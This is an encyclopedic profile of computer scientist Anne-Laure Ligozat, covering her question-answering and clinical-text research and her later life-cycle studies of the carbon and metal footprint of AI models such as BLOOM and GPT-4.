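# Anne-Laure Ligozat: from language processing to the environmental impacts of AI

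## Who is Anne-Laure Ligozat, and what did she study in language processing?

Anne-Laure Ligozat is a French computer scientist who studies the environmental impacts of computing, especially of artificial intelligence. Her best-known paper, published in 2023, estimates the carbon footprint of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). She took up this subject after about fifteen years in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that makes programs analyse or produce human language. The bibliography site csauthors.net lists at least 82 papers by her between 2005 and 2025. Most of the titles up to 2019 are about question answering, medical text, dialogue systems, simplification or regional languages, while nearly all of those from 2021 on are about energy, carbon or the climate.

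### Posts and institutions

Ligozat trained at LIMSI, a computer science laboratory in Orsay, south of Paris, under the CNRS, the French national research organisation. A later LIMSI thesis, *Questions-Réponses en domaine ouvert* (Foucault, 2013), gives the laboratory's full name as *Laboratoire d'Informatique Mécanique et Sciences de l'Ingénieur*, which mentions mechanics and engineering but not language. But LIMSI had a strong group of language researchers, and Ligozat wrote with them for years. Her main co-authors were Brigitte Grau, Anne Vilnat and Isabelle Robba on question answering, Sophie Rosset on dialogue, and Pierre Zweigenbaum and Aurélie Névéol on medical text.

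Anne-Laure Ligozat was a doctoral student in 2004, when she wrote *Système de Question Réponse* for a student conference in Fez (Ligozat, 2004). The paper gave 2006 as the expected year of her thesis defence, and she defended that year. Her thesis at Université Paris-Sud is titled *Exploitation et fusion de connaissances locales pour la recherche d'informations précises*, roughly "using and merging local knowledge to find precise information".

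She teaches at ENSIIE, the *École Nationale Supérieure d'Informatique pour l'Industrie et l'Entreprise* (Polytechnique Insights' profile, *Anne-Laure Ligozat*). It is a public school of computing and applied mathematics with about 500 students and two degree programmes, according to her slides on teaching, *Comment intégrer les enjeux environnementaux dans les formations en informatique ?* (Ligozat, 2025). She had joined it by 2015, since *Recherche d’information précise dans des sources d’information structurées et non structurées* (Grau, Ligozat and Gleize, 2015) lists ENSIIE in her address.

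In *Anne-Laure Ligozat*, an undated profile on a website for scientists who avoid flying, Ligozat gave her post as associate professor at ENSIIE and LIMSI. Associate professor is the usual translation of *maître de conférences*, the lower of the two main permanent ranks in French universities. Her page on the French open archive HAL, also titled *Anne-Laure Ligozat* and undated, lists her as full professor (*professeur*), the higher rank, at ENSIIE and LISN, the larger laboratory that succeeded LIMSI. She was presumably promoted after 9 December 2016, the date on her habilitation memoir. Candidates for a professorship normally need the habilitation, or HDR, a qualification above the doctorate that allows its holder to supervise doctoral research.

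### Relations as the common thread

Ligozat's NLP papers cover topics as varied as kidney physiology, multiple-choice tests and Alsatian place names. Her habilitation, *Compréhension ciblée de textes par reconnaissance de relations* (Ligozat, 2016), describes most of this work as "targeted understanding". A program of this kind extracts a partial or simplified representation that serves one application, rather than trying to understand the whole text. To do this, it has to recognise relations.

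Some of these relations hold within one sentence. In the memoir's example, a question asks which civil-rights association Rosa Parks campaigned for, and a text reports that she had been active within the NAACP. To answer, a program can detect that the sentence links a person to an organisation by affiliation. Other relations hold between two sentences, when one could replace the other. "Had been active within" and "was a member of" are close enough in meaning that a program can replace the first with the second to make the text easier to read, or match the two to find an answer. The memoir's subtitle, "or how to establish simple relations with one's neighbours", is a joke on this idea.

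A verb or preposition often marks the relation explicitly within a sentence, but there may be no marker between sentences, so the program has to estimate how close the sentences are in meaning from the knowledge of the language it has. For both cases, Ligozat describes a fairly constant routine of building and studying a collection of texts, defining a model of the problem, and only then proposing and testing a method.

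### How a question-answering system worked

Question answering means finding a precise answer to a question in a collection of texts, instead of returning a list of documents. As a student, Ligozat worked on QALC, a system that did this for English. A question from her 2004 paper, "Who killed Lee Harvey Oswald?", illustrates the whole process.

The first step was to analyse the question. A parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure, established that the answer must be a person, that the question was about Oswald (the "focus") and that the person sought was his killer. This step also produced keywords for a search engine.

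The search engine then returned documents. QALC searched them for the question's terms and their variants, and kept the most promising documents. Another module tagged named entities, which are expressions that identify a particular person, place, organisation or date. Sentences that resembled the question became candidates.

Ligozat's own work began with the third step, answer extraction. If a question called for a named entity, QALC chose the entity of the right type nearest to the question's words. For example, when asked what year Alaska was purchased, it could pick 1867 from a sentence about William Seward negotiating the purchase. For other questions, it used patterns. "Name a stimulant" calls for a kind of stimulant, so the phrase "stimulants such as Ritalin" fits, and QALC could check such a constraint in WordNet, a database of word meanings. "What does Knight Ridder publish?" should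 match a sentence that begins "Knight Ridder published".

The nearest-entity rule fails when the question is who killed Lee Harvey Oswald. One candidate sentence contained the words "Jack Ruby, who killed J.F. Kennedy assassin Lee Harvey Oswald". Kennedy's name is the closest to Oswald's, so QALC would answer that Kennedy killed Oswald. A dictionary of meanings doesn't help, because both candidates are men's names, but grammar does, because it shows that Ruby was the killer.

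Ligozat therefore built a module that compared the grammatical relations in the question with those in each candidate sentence and accepted identical or equivalent ones. For "Who is the evil H.R. Director in Dilbert?", it could accept both "Catbert is the evil H.R. Director" and "Catbert, the evil H.R. Director", which uses an apposition instead of a verb.

QALC had a lot of room to improve. It answered 29% of questions correctly when the answer was a named entity and 20% otherwise. It had come ninth of 34 systems in the 2002 round of TREC, the field's international evaluation, where the best system reached 83%. To estimate how much a parser could help, Ligozat took 106 TREC questions at random and checked by hand what a perfect parser would have done with QALC's answers. It would have confirmed 45% of the right answers, wrongly rejected 5% of them, and rejected 12.5% of the wrong answers.

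She considered this a clear gain in reliability. The gain in accuracy is less clear, because rejecting a bad answer does not by itself supply a better one. If QALC was right about a quarter of the time, as its scores suggest, a perfect parser would have rejected about ten bad answers in the sample and one good one. She also pointed out that real parsers make errors, so real results would be lower, and she expected her module to be precise but to often return no result. For example, to find what school Emmitt Smith attended, it would have to use the phrase "Emmitt Smith, then a freshman at Escambia High School", whose grammar is nothing like the question's.

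The same paper contains the idea behind the thesis title. Ligozat wanted to merge information from several passages, both to build answers and to justify them, because sometimes no single passage is enough. To find which Spanish rider won a stage of the 2002 Tour de France, for example, a program may need the stage results from one passage and the riders' nationalities from another, and must establish that the two belong together. She also doubted that the TREC questions were a good test, because over 95% of those from 1999 to 2001 asked for plain facts or simple reasoning, which she called far from representative of what people really need.

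### From extraction to validation

The group adapted the approach to French in a system named FRASQUES, which it entered in EQueR, an evaluation launched by the French research ministry. A bilingual system, MUSCLEF, took part in the European campaign CLEF in 2006. It had to search for the answer to a question in texts written in another language, so a bad translation of one term could disrupt every later step. In *L’extraction des réponses dans un système de question-réponse*, Ligozat, Grau and colleagues (2006) addressed harder questions, those whose answer is not a named entity, and used a parser named Cass to mark the answer in candidate sentences.

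A fourth step, answer validation, became a task of its own around this time. Ligozat, Grau and colleagues (2007), in *Systèmes de questions-réponses*, define it as estimating whether an answer is correct given the passage that a system offers as justification. The team entered an evaluation of this task in 2006. The habilitation later described the general method, in which the question is rewritten as a statement (H) containing the proposed answer. The answer is accepted if a human reading the passage (T) could reasonably conclude H, a relation researchers call textual entailment. In the Oswald case, H would be "J.F. Kennedy killed Lee Harvey Oswald", which the passage does not support.

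In *Apports de la linguistique dans les systèmes de recherche d'informations précises*, a survey that Ligozat co-wrote, Zweigenbaum, Grau and colleagues (2008) asked whether question answering could make do with essentially numerical methods and very little linguistic knowledge, as earlier search technology had. The answer has mostly turned out to be yes. Neural networks trained on very large amounts of text, and then large language models that write an answer directly, replaced the hand-built chains of modules.

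Before that happened, Ligozat and Grau had turned to a different source of answers, knowledge bases such as DBpedia. These store facts as formal relations, so a program can translate a question into a query. "Who is the daughter of Bill Clinton married to?" becomes a search for a person who is the spouse of someone who is a child of Bill Clinton. The question doesn't have to name the daughter, but the program has to match "married to" with the relation *spouse*. Texts and databases each hold information the other lacks, so the two researchers wanted systems that used both together. In 2015 Grau and colleagues examined which questions would suit this approach. They annotated 9,227 questions and found at least one named entity in 59% of them, which makes a combined search possible in principle. To answer "Where was Martin Luther King's assassin born?", for example, a system would likely find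 the assassin's name in a text and the birthplace in a database.

Ligozat argued that none of the existing systems that claimed to combine the two was truly hybrid, because each relied on one main source and used the other only for checking or when the first search failed. At the time, she and Grau were supervising Romain Beaumont's thesis on representing questions in a way that would work for both kinds of source.

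### Reading hospital reports

Her medical research applied the other half of the scheme, relations inside a sentence. In 2010 the LIMSI team entered i2b2, an international evaluation that used hospital reports from several US medical centres. A 2011 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, with Anne-Lyse Minard as first author, describes the three tasks. A program had to find the medical concepts in a report (problems, treatments and tests), then judge their status, such as whether a problem was present or only hypothetical, and then classify the relations between them. There were eight relations, including a treatment improving, worsening or causing a problem, a test revealing a problem, and one problem indicating another.

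Minard, a doctoral student who worked with Grau and Ligozat, built Remed, the system for the third task. It treated each pair of concepts as a classification problem, recording features of the words before, between and after the two concepts, such as their distance, grammatical categories and medical types. A support vector machine, a standard learning method of the period, then assigned the pair a relation or none. Hospital reports contain many long lists, which separate related concepts, so Remed first removed the other items listed alongside the two concepts it was examining.

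Remed came third, with an F-measure of 0.707 on the test reports against 0.736 for the winner. The F-measure, 2PR/(P + R), combines precision P, the share of a system's answers that are right, with recall R, the share of right answers that the system finds. Ligozat reports that Remed could not learn relations with few examples, a weakness the average hides. The team had to cover these relations, notably treatments that make a problem worse, with hand-written patterns.

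In follow-up experiments, adding syntactic information as extra features did not improve the i2b2 results, but comparing whole syntax trees did, mainly for concepts that were far apart. The team also tried four ways of simplifying sentences before classifying them. None raised the score, but Remed got different cases right with and without simplification, and combining the two sets of predictions improved the F-measure by 1.5%.

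A second project with Minard extracted experimental results from articles on kidney physiology to fill a database that modellers use. Here a "relation" links more than two things: a number, its unit, the organ, the species and the temperature. On 15 articles containing 855 results, the system reached a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.51, so about half of what it proposed was wrong. The team deliberately favoured recall over precision, because earlier research suggested that database curators prefer a complete list they can prune. To spot the numbers, they used simple rules, which missed none, instead of a learned method with a better F-measure (0.85 against 0.77). In a test with five experts, the tool cut the time per result from 174 seconds by hand to 105, and the experts recorded almost twice as many results.

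Systems like Remed need annotated examples, but few French medical texts are available for research. From 2013 Ligozat worked with Névéol, Louise Deléger, Cyril Grouin, Thierry Hamon and Leonardo Campillos on a collection of 500 French clinical reports from different hospitals and specialities, which they published in 2018 as MERLOT. Most of the intellectual effort went into the annotation scheme, which had to suit any kind of clinical document, stay close to existing medical vocabularies and remain small enough for annotators to use. The version in the habilitation lists 37 labels for relations, changes and degrees of certainty, from *Treats* and *Reveals* to *Before* and *Worsen*. If a test finds no sign of a disease, annotators still record that the test "reveals" the disease, but mark the disease as negated, so the scheme doesn't need a negative version of every relation. When Ligozat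 wrote the habilitation, the team had a first program for annotating entities but not yet one for relations.

### Simpler French, virtual patients and regional languages

Text simplification rewrites a text so that a particular group of readers, such as language learners or dyslexic children, can read it more easily. French had no collection of texts simplified by professional editors, so Ligozat, Laetitia Brouwers, Thomas François and Delphine Bernhard assembled 7,460 articles from Vikidia, an encyclopaedia for children, and 6,178 with the same titles from Wikipedia. They also included tales by Perrault, Maupassant and Daudet, along with versions of those tales for learners. They paired sentences that gave the same information, used the pairs to develop a typology of simplifications, and built a system based on that typology. The encyclopaedia articles have a limitation, because a Vikidia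 article is not necessarily a rewriting of its Wikipedia counterpart. Ligozat cites a check of 200 sentence pairs from the comparable English collection, in which only half were real simplifications.

With Rosset, Zweigenbaum and others, she worked on Patient Genesys, a training tool in which medical students question a virtual patient in 3D. With Grau and Van-Minh Pho, she worked on judging the wrong options in multiple-choice tests, which should be similar in kind to the right answer. Her last large language project concerned Alsatian, Occitan and Picard, regional languages of France that had few annotated texts, even for basic tasks like labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on. Ligozat and Bernhard addressed this by drawing on related languages with more resources. In 2013 they used German to tag Alsatian, in a paper whose Alsatian title means roughly "It's almost like German, isn't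 it?" A journal article covering three regional languages followed in 2019, a year before her first paper on making research more sustainable.

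## How did she move from language processing to the environmental impact of computing?

Ligozat moved gradually from language processing to the environmental impact of computing, and for a while she published on both. DBLP, a computer science bibliography, lists a paper of hers at a French NLP conference in June 2020, three months before her first article on sustainable research.

By then Ligozat had probably written her profile for No Fly Climate Sci, a website for scientists who avoid flying, because in it she still called herself a computer scientist in NLP and listed her laboratory as LIMSI, which LISN replaced at the start of 2021. She wrote that she attended conferences only if they were not too far away, and travelled by train as much as possible. She described administrative difficulties in having to justify the price of the train compared with the plane, and in booking, which could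 be more complicated. She was also "often shocked" at how little some colleagues considered their environmental impact.

### Ten rules for researchers

In 2019 LIMSI created a sustainable development committee, which began by assessing the laboratory's carbon footprint for 2018. Ligozat, Névéol and colleagues (2020) drew on the committee's work for *Ten simple rules to make your research more sustainable*, an article in *PLoS Computational Biology*. The other two authors were Emmanuelle Frenoux, a computer scientist at ENSIIE and LIMSI, and Bénédicte Daly, the laboratory's communication officer.

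The first rule is that "cherry-picking is allowed", so a reader can start with any of the others: getting informed, taking the train instead of the plane, attending conferences remotely, sharing and reusing work, supporting staff-led initiatives, evaluating the impact of one's own research, working on sustainability questions, bringing green habits from home to the laboratory, and raising awareness.

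The evidence is most concrete for travel, which caused half of LIMSI's emissions in 2018. About 35% of the total came from trips to conferences and fieldwork and 15% from commuting. In the article's comparison of two medium-length journeys, the train emitted 1% as much as the plane between Paris and Turin, and 9.2% as much between New York and Washington. Both train journeys took a little over two hours longer than the flights, roughly the time air passengers spend getting to the airport and through security. A LIMSI handout reproduced in the article attributes 99% of the travel footprint to planes, but this can only be true of work trips, since commuting alone made up 30% of travel emissions.

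Trains can't replace the flights that emit the most, however. A return flight from Paris to San Francisco emits 2.9 tonnes of CO2 per passenger, compared with 314 kg for Paris to Toulouse. The authors accept that their rule may achieve little in a laboratory where long flights dominate, and conclude that researchers should also make fewer long trips. They cite a study that found flying has little influence on senior academics' professional success.

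The seventh rule concerns computing itself. When two methods perform equally well, researchers should ask which has the smaller carbon footprint. LIMSI had a practical reason to care, because its server room accounted for two thirds of its €90,000 annual electricity bill. But the authors warn that a more efficient learning algorithm may lead people to run more experiments, so that energy use does not fall. This rebound effect became a recurring theme in Ligozat's work.

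### The reasons she has given

Ligozat made a general case for changing research topics in a talk at Paris-Saclay, *La recherche en informatique face aux crises environnementales* (Ligozat, 2023). She argued that much computing research has no connection with environmental problems and that funders steer researchers towards economic growth. She quoted the CNRS ethics committee and Labos 1point5, a researchers' collective, on scientists' duty to question how others will use their findings, assess the potential environmental impact of their own work and decide which subjects not to study. She considered low-tech computing, resilient computing and the harm done by digital technology to be neglected subjects whose study could benefit society.

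She also gave examples of researchers who had changed topics, such as from bioinformatics to the low-carbon transition of laboratories, or from checking embedded systems to analysing the potential of "smart" technologies, but she did not include her own move. She advised anyone considering such a change to get trained, step outside their discipline, and accept that it takes a long time and that they will lack expertise.

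Ligozat gave more specific reasons for choosing AI in *Environmental impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture for a master's programme. She cited its massive data and demand for computation, and people's habit of presenting it as a solution without considering its negative impacts.

### From electricity to carbon

NLP researchers had started to discuss the problem in 2019, when Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum published estimates of the emissions from training language models. Their highest estimate was about 284 tonnes of CO2e (carbon dioxide equivalent, the common unit for greenhouse gases), for an automated search through many possible network designs, not for training one model. Google researchers later put the real figure nearly 90 times lower. For training BERT, a widely used language model of the time, Strubell and her colleagues estimated only about 650 kg. Roy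 Schwartz and colleagues then proposed "Green AI", in which researchers would judge a method by its efficiency as well as its accuracy.

Most such estimates use the same basic formula:

emissions = equipment energy use × PUE × carbon intensity

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy use of its computing equipment, so it accounts for cooling and other overheads. Carbon intensity is the amount of greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity.

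Suppose a job uses 100 kWh in a data centre with a PUE of 1.5, so the centre draws 150 kWh in total. In France, at the 2020 value of 39 g per kWh, the job emits about 5.9 kg of CO2e. In a country at the European Union's 2017 average of 294 g, it emits 44 kg, over seven times as much. Electricity has since become cleaner in both France and the EU, but location still makes a large difference.

### Comparing the measuring tools

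By 2021 several free tools could do this calculation, and Ligozat designed a study to compare them. For *Evaluating the carbon footprint of NLP methods* (2021), Bannour, Ghannay and colleagues reviewed 85 publications, selected six tools and tried them on the same experiments. Ligozat also developed the list of criteria and wrote the first draft, while Nesrine Bannour and Sahar Ghannay ran the experiments and Aurélie Névéol searched the literature.

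The test used named entity recognition, which Ligozat had needed for question answering. They trained two neural networks on French press and medical texts, once on a laboratory server and once on a shared computing facility. The table gives the results for the longest job, which took 2 hours and 44 minutes on the server.

| Tool | How it obtains the energy use | Energy (kWh) | Carbon intensity for France (g/kWh) | Reported emissions (g CO2e) |
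|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Algorithms | Details entered by the user | 1.38 | 39 | 350 |
| Cumulator | Run time and a typical chip's power | not reported | one fixed value | 302 |
| ML CO2 Impact | Details entered by the user | 0.68 | 432 (default) | 290 |
| Carbontracker | Readings from the hardware | 0.81 | 294 (EU average) | 238 |
| Experiment Impact Tracker | Readings from the hardware | 1.40 | 48 | 78 |
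| Energy Usage | Readings from the hardware | 0.001 | 424 | 0.5 |

The highest result is about 700 times the lowest. The result from the tool Energy Usage is the easiest to explain, because the tool seems to have ignored the graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computation in training a neural network. The team reported this to the tool's developers as a possible bug. Without Energy Usage, the highest result is still 4.5 times the lowest.

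Carbon intensity explains most of the remaining difference. Carbontracker applied a European average to a job run in France, and the default in ML CO2 Impact was more than ten times the true French value. Multiplying the energy figures from the four other tools that report them by the French value of 39 g gives results between 27 and 55 g. The paper lists 39 g as the French value in Green Algorithms, but the tool's reported emissions and energy imply about 254 g. The tools also treat overheads differently. Two assume a PUE of 1.67 and one a PUE of 1.58, while others leave it out for a private server.

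These amounts are tiny. Even 350 g is about 900 times less than the figure in the ten rules for a Paris–Toulouse return flight. However, one training run is a poor guide to a research project's emissions, because researchers test many configurations before the run they publish. Of the six tools, only Green Algorithms highlighted this, with a factor by which users can multiply the result.

A more basic limitation is that all six count only the electricity equipment uses while working, and leave out idle time, manufacturing and disposal. Bannour and colleagues cite a study of a data centre in Grenoble in which manufacturing caused around 40% of the emissions from an hour of computing, and they could not find a published estimate for the production of a GPU. Ligozat's later work on life cycle assessment addresses this gap.

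In their workshop slides, the four researchers gave two reasons for these measurements. The first was that research has to become sustainable, and the second was that NLP needs to evaluate methods by more than their rank on public accuracy leaderboards. Their experiment supports the second reason. On the press texts, the newer network raised the F-measure from 73.9 to 80.7 but took nearly three times as long to train. On the medical texts, a dictionary-based method with a low carbon footprint still had the best published result.

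### The footprint of a gigabyte

Ligozat was already working outside NLP by this time. She was third author of *Assessing the carbon footprint of the data transmission on a backbone network* (Ficher, Berthoud et al., 2021), presented in March 2021. The network was RENATER, which connects French universities and research centres. Earlier studies had mostly estimated the internet's electricity use and left out the rest of the equipment's life cycle.

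The team measured the electricity consumption and traffic of most of the devices along a route. They then applied the formula above and divided the emissions by the traffic. They added a share of the emissions from making and transporting the equipment, spread over all the data it would carry in its lifetime, and smaller shares for the optical fibre and the supervision centre. The result was between 0.6 and 2 g of CO2e per gigabyte, depending on the day and the route. A more local transmission had higher emissions per gigabyte than one across France.

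Ficher (2022) later presented the work in *Empreinte carbone de la transmission de données sur le réseau RENATER*, giving an average footprint of 1.5 g per gigabyte between Orsay and Montpellier. RENATER carried about 1.3 million gigabytes a day in 2019. If every gigabyte had this footprint, a day's traffic would emit two tonnes, less than one passenger's return flight from Paris to San Francisco. The real figure must be higher, as Ficher acknowledged, because the study leaves out buildings, the disposal of equipment, users' own devices and the local networks that connect them to the backbone.

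### Teaching the subject

ENSIIE taught almost nothing about environmental issues in 2019. By 2025, according to Ligozat, its students had a 14-hour course on environmental issues in their first year, 21 hours on the impacts of computing in their second and 42 hours on green IT in their third. In one exercise, they estimate the impact of an AI model and examine how the estimate changes with the PUE, the electricity mix, the manufacture of the servers and the use of the model after training. Ligozat has also taught master's students at Université Paris-Saclay, which lists her, Frenoux and Fanny Pouyet as the teachers of a 2021–22 course on measuring computing's impact over the whole life cycle.

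Teachers elsewhere had little to work from, so Ligozat and Kevin Marquet, a computer scientist at INSA Lyon, coordinated a common framework of what computing students should know. Boulet, Bouveret and colleagues (2020) published it in September as *Référentiel de connaissances pour un numérique éco-responsable*. It covers the environmental context, the impacts of digital technology, ways to measure them and ways to reduce them, with reading for each topic. The ten authors cited a 2018 report by the Shift Project, a French think tank, which found that only 11% of higher education programmes had compulsory teaching on climate and energy. They listed knowledge instead of skills because they suspected that the difficulty of designing a syllabus was holding teachers back.

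Many of the same people then wrote *How to Integrate Environmental Challenges in Computing Curricula?* (Ligozat, Marquet and colleagues, 2022) for SIGCSE, a large conference on computing education. In her 2025 slides, Ligozat drew on experience with students to recommend that teachers involve them actively through debate, choose topics close to their lives, and discuss the role of engineers so that students feel entitled to take a position. She also noted that teachers can feel unqualified, have few complete resources, need other disciplines and struggle to find room in the timetable. The need for other disciplines is a particular problem at ENSIIE, a small school with only two.

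### EcoInfo and Labos 1point5

The teaching framework came from EcoInfo, a French group that works to reduce the harmful environmental and social effects of digital technology. The group was created in 2006 and became a CNRS service group in 2012 (EcoInfo, 2023). Mallarino (2024) put its membership at about 60 engineers, teachers and researchers. EcoInfo also offers EcoDiag, an online service that, as Orgerie explains, estimates the footprint of a set of digital equipment. Its working group on AI supplied the initial shortlist for the tool survey.

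Besides coordinating the framework, Ligozat helped to start a series of EcoInfo workshops on the future of computing. *L'informatique en temps de crises environnementales* (Bugeau and Ligozat, 2025) describes four sessions in the first half of 2022, each with between six and about twenty participants. Participants discussed how digital technology might change in Europe by 2035 and what this would mean for computing research and teaching in France. They listed possible changes, such as component shortages or carbon quotas for travel, then rated how important each was and how well the profession was prepared for it. They judged that nobody was taking concrete action on most of these changes. One group discussed a halving of work trips, which could damage the careers of young researchers who need to be seen at conferences, and suggested sending junior staff instead of senior ones. The sessions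 were small and drew mainly on computing researchers, some of them already in EcoInfo, so the results reflect the views of concerned people more than the expectations of the profession.

Labos 1point5 is a collective that studies and tries to reduce the footprint of research in every discipline. Its main tool, GES 1point5, calculates a laboratory's greenhouse gas emissions, and Estevez Torres counts more than 4,000 completed assessments. Ligozat recommends the collective in her publications and talks, but they don't mention her holding a post in it. The ten rules direct French laboratories to it for help with their carbon footprint. In her 2023 talk she presented its calculator and its 2020 survey of research staff, and in 2025 she and Bugeau cited it as one example of a place where researchers can discuss these questions together.

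## How does she measure the footprint of an AI model, and what has she found?

Ligozat measures the footprint of an AI model with life cycle assessment (LCA), a standardised method that adds up several kinds of environmental impact, from raw materials to waste. Unlike the carbon calculators she compared in 2021, LCA covers the manufacture of computers and impacts other than carbon. Using LCA, she and her co-authors found that the electricity for the computation itself caused only about half of one large model's training emissions. They also found that the footprint of training prominent models has risen steeply, even though hardware has become far more efficient.

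### How life cycle assessment works

An assessor splits the life of a product into phases. For a server, these are raw material extraction, manufacturing, transport, use, and end of life (recycling or disposal). The assessor then estimates several impacts for each phase, such as greenhouse gas emissions, metal depletion, water use and toxicity.

Morand, Ligozat and Névéol (2024) explain in *MLCA* that they cover so much in order to detect "impact shifting". If a laboratory replaces a working server with a more efficient one, its electricity use falls, but a factory has to make the new server and the old one becomes waste. A tool that counts only electricity would show the savings but not the impacts of manufacturing and waste.

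The metallic resource depletion indicator (ADPe) weights each metal by its scarcity and expresses the total in kilograms of antimony equivalent. The same paper counts using up 1 kg of copper as about 0.02 kg of antimony.

A server runs many jobs in its lifetime, so each job should carry only part of the impact of making it. Ligozat and her co-authors divide this impact by hours of use:

embodied impact of a job = production impact × hours the job takes ÷ total hours of use in the hardware's lifetime

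Ligozat's papers have used different assumptions about how long a server lasts and how busy it is, so their results for manufacturing are not directly comparable. Suppose making a server emits 2,500 kg of CO2e. Under one set of assumptions, the server lasts six years and is busy 85% of the time, so it provides 44,676 hours of use and each hour accounts for 56 g. Under another, it lasts three years and is busy half the time, so each hour accounts for 190 g.

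### The footprint of BLOOM

The language model BLOOM came out of BigScience, an open research collaboration started by French NLP researchers and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The project had a public grant of computing time on the French supercomputer Jean Zay, and over 1,200 people registered to take part. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) lists Ligozat among the contributors to evaluation and interpretability. She studied the model's carbon footprint with Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face and Sylvain Viguier of the chip company Graphcore. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) was the first attempt to include equipment manufacture and deployment in the footprint of a large language model.

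The final training run took 118 days on an average of 384 GPUs, or 1.08 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). The authors could not track power use for the whole run, so they assumed the processors' rated maximum of 400 watts, which was reasonable because the processors were almost fully busy. This gives 433,196 kWh. They used a carbon intensity of 57 g of CO2e per kWh for French electricity, so the computation emitted 24.7 tonnes of CO2e.

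To find out what else used power, the team measured the relevant part of Jean Zay in different states. With the servers off, the network, cooling and other infrastructure drew 27 kW. Turning the servers on but leaving them idle added 64 kW, and training BLOOM added another 109 kW. Computation therefore accounted for only about 54% of the power. The servers' idle consumption added 14.6 tonnes to the footprint.

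Manufacturing added 11.2 tonnes, 7.6 for the servers and 3.6 for the GPUs, which brought the total to 50.5 tonnes. The manufacturing estimate is the least certain part of the total, because Ligozat and her co-authors had to use the figure for a similar server and Nvidia did not disclose the footprint of its GPUs. They used 150 kg per GPU, which they described as a lower bound. The total leaves out the 27 kW of infrastructure, which would have added about 6 tonnes.

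BLOOM's footprint is small for a model of its size, mainly because of where it was trained. It used a third more electricity than OPT, a Meta model of almost the same size, but caused only about a third as much in emissions as OPT did. GPT-3, also of similar size, used three times as much electricity as BLOOM and emitted 20 times as much.

Luccioni and colleagues also measured inference, the stage after training when people use the model. They ran BLOOM on 16 GPUs in a Google data centre for about 18 days, during which it received 230,768 requests. It used 914 kWh in total and emitted about 19 kg of CO2e a day. That is around 4 watt-hours per request, but about three quarters of the energy went into keeping the model in memory.

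At that rate, the service would take seven years to emit as much as the training did. But it handled only 558 requests an hour. A thousand such services together would match the training emissions in under three days, so whether training or use emits more depends mostly on how heavily a model is used.

BigScience had also trained several smaller models to settle on a design, and the final run caused just 37% of the project's 66.3 tonnes of emissions from computation. The article puts the project's full footprint at 123.8 tonnes, but this seems to be an arithmetic error. It apparently adds the 73.3 tonnes for the whole project's idle power and manufacturing to the final run's 50.5 tonnes instead of the 66.3. The correct sum is about 140 tonnes.

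### A tool for other models

Few researchers can measure a supercomputer in this way. Clément Morand, a doctoral student at LISN, therefore worked with Ligozat and Névéol to build a tool called MLCA (Machine Learning life Cycle Assessment). Researchers can use it before running a program to estimate the impacts of running it on given hardware for a given number of hours. The tool covers both the production and use of the hardware, and reports carbon, metals and total energy.

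Graphics cards were the hardest part because no manufacturer had published the impacts of making them. MLCA estimates these impacts from the area of the processor chip and the amount of memory, plus a fixed amount for everything else on the card. The fixed amount comes from the only LCA the team knew of that included graphics cards, which were small and had no memory.

Morand and colleagues tested the tool on two Dell servers without graphics cards, and its estimates of the carbon emitted in making the servers were 6% and 11% below the manufacturer's. They then applied the tool to BLOOM.

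| Source of emissions (tonnes CO2e) | Luccioni and colleagues | MLCA |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the computation | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| Idle servers and, in MLCA, infrastructure | 14.6 | 19.8 |
| Manufacture of the hardware | 11.2 | 15 |
| Total | 50.5 | 59 |

MLCA takes its overheads from the Jean Zay measurements, so the agreement on electricity is not independent evidence. The manufacturing figures differ mainly because MLCA attributes 330 kg to each graphics card instead of 150. Memory accounts for 290 kg of this, so the result depends heavily on how the tool models memory chips.

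MLCA also gave a first estimate of metal depletion, 1.2 kg of antimony equivalent, which is the same as using up about 60 kg of copper. Nearly all of it came from manufacturing. Moving a job to a country with cleaner electricity therefore cuts its carbon footprint but barely reduces metal depletion. Keeping servers longer and using them more fully reduces both. The team could not check its metal figures against others because nobody had published any for an AI system.

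### Ten years of training

Morand, Névéol and Ligozat then used MLCA to study how the impacts of training have changed over time, using a database of notable AI models from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the development of AI. The first paper, Morand, Ligozat and Névéol's *How Green Can AI Be?*, appeared in December 2024. A larger one followed in October 2025, which they have since revised and retitled *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*.

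The database contains 897 models, but only 234 have enough information for an estimate. For 131 of these, the developers reported how many graphics cards they used and for how long. For the other 103, the authors divided the total number of calculations in training by the cards' peak speed. Cards rarely run at peak speed, so the authors compared the two methods on 100 models that had data for both, and found that cards typically reached about 27% of it.

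Their worked example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023:

- **Time:** Epoch AI's data imply 57 million GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 cards.
- **Electricity for the servers:** Each card, with its share of the server, draws about 480 watts, which gives 27.4 GWh.
- **Electricity for the data centre:** A PUE of 1.2 raises this to 32.8 GWh.
- **Carbon from electricity:** At the US average carbon intensity, this emits about 12,200 tonnes of CO2e.
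- **Manufacture of the hardware:** This adds 3,300 tonnes, for a total of roughly 15,000.

The metals come to 300 kg of antimony equivalent, 250 times the estimate for BLOOM.

The authors note that this total is close to an earlier estimate of 12,000 to 15,000 tonnes, which covered only energy. However, OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's hardware or training time, so outside estimates may agree only because they start from the same assumptions. Other estimates are much lower. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) cites one of 7.2 GWh and 3,088 tonnes.

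Across all the models, manufacturing caused 23% of the carbon footprint on average and 99% of the metal depletion. The paper's text gives the carbon share as "around a third", which is too high, because its table shows 25% or less for three quarters of the models. The 2024 paper found only 15% because it left out the servers' memory.

The main result is that energy use, carbon emissions and metal depletion all grew exponentially between about 2012 and 2025. Newer models used more cards, and manufacturing each card had a greater environmental impact. The growth is statistically clear, but a model's release date explains only 30 to 35% of the variation in its footprint. Developers still release small models alongside very large ones.

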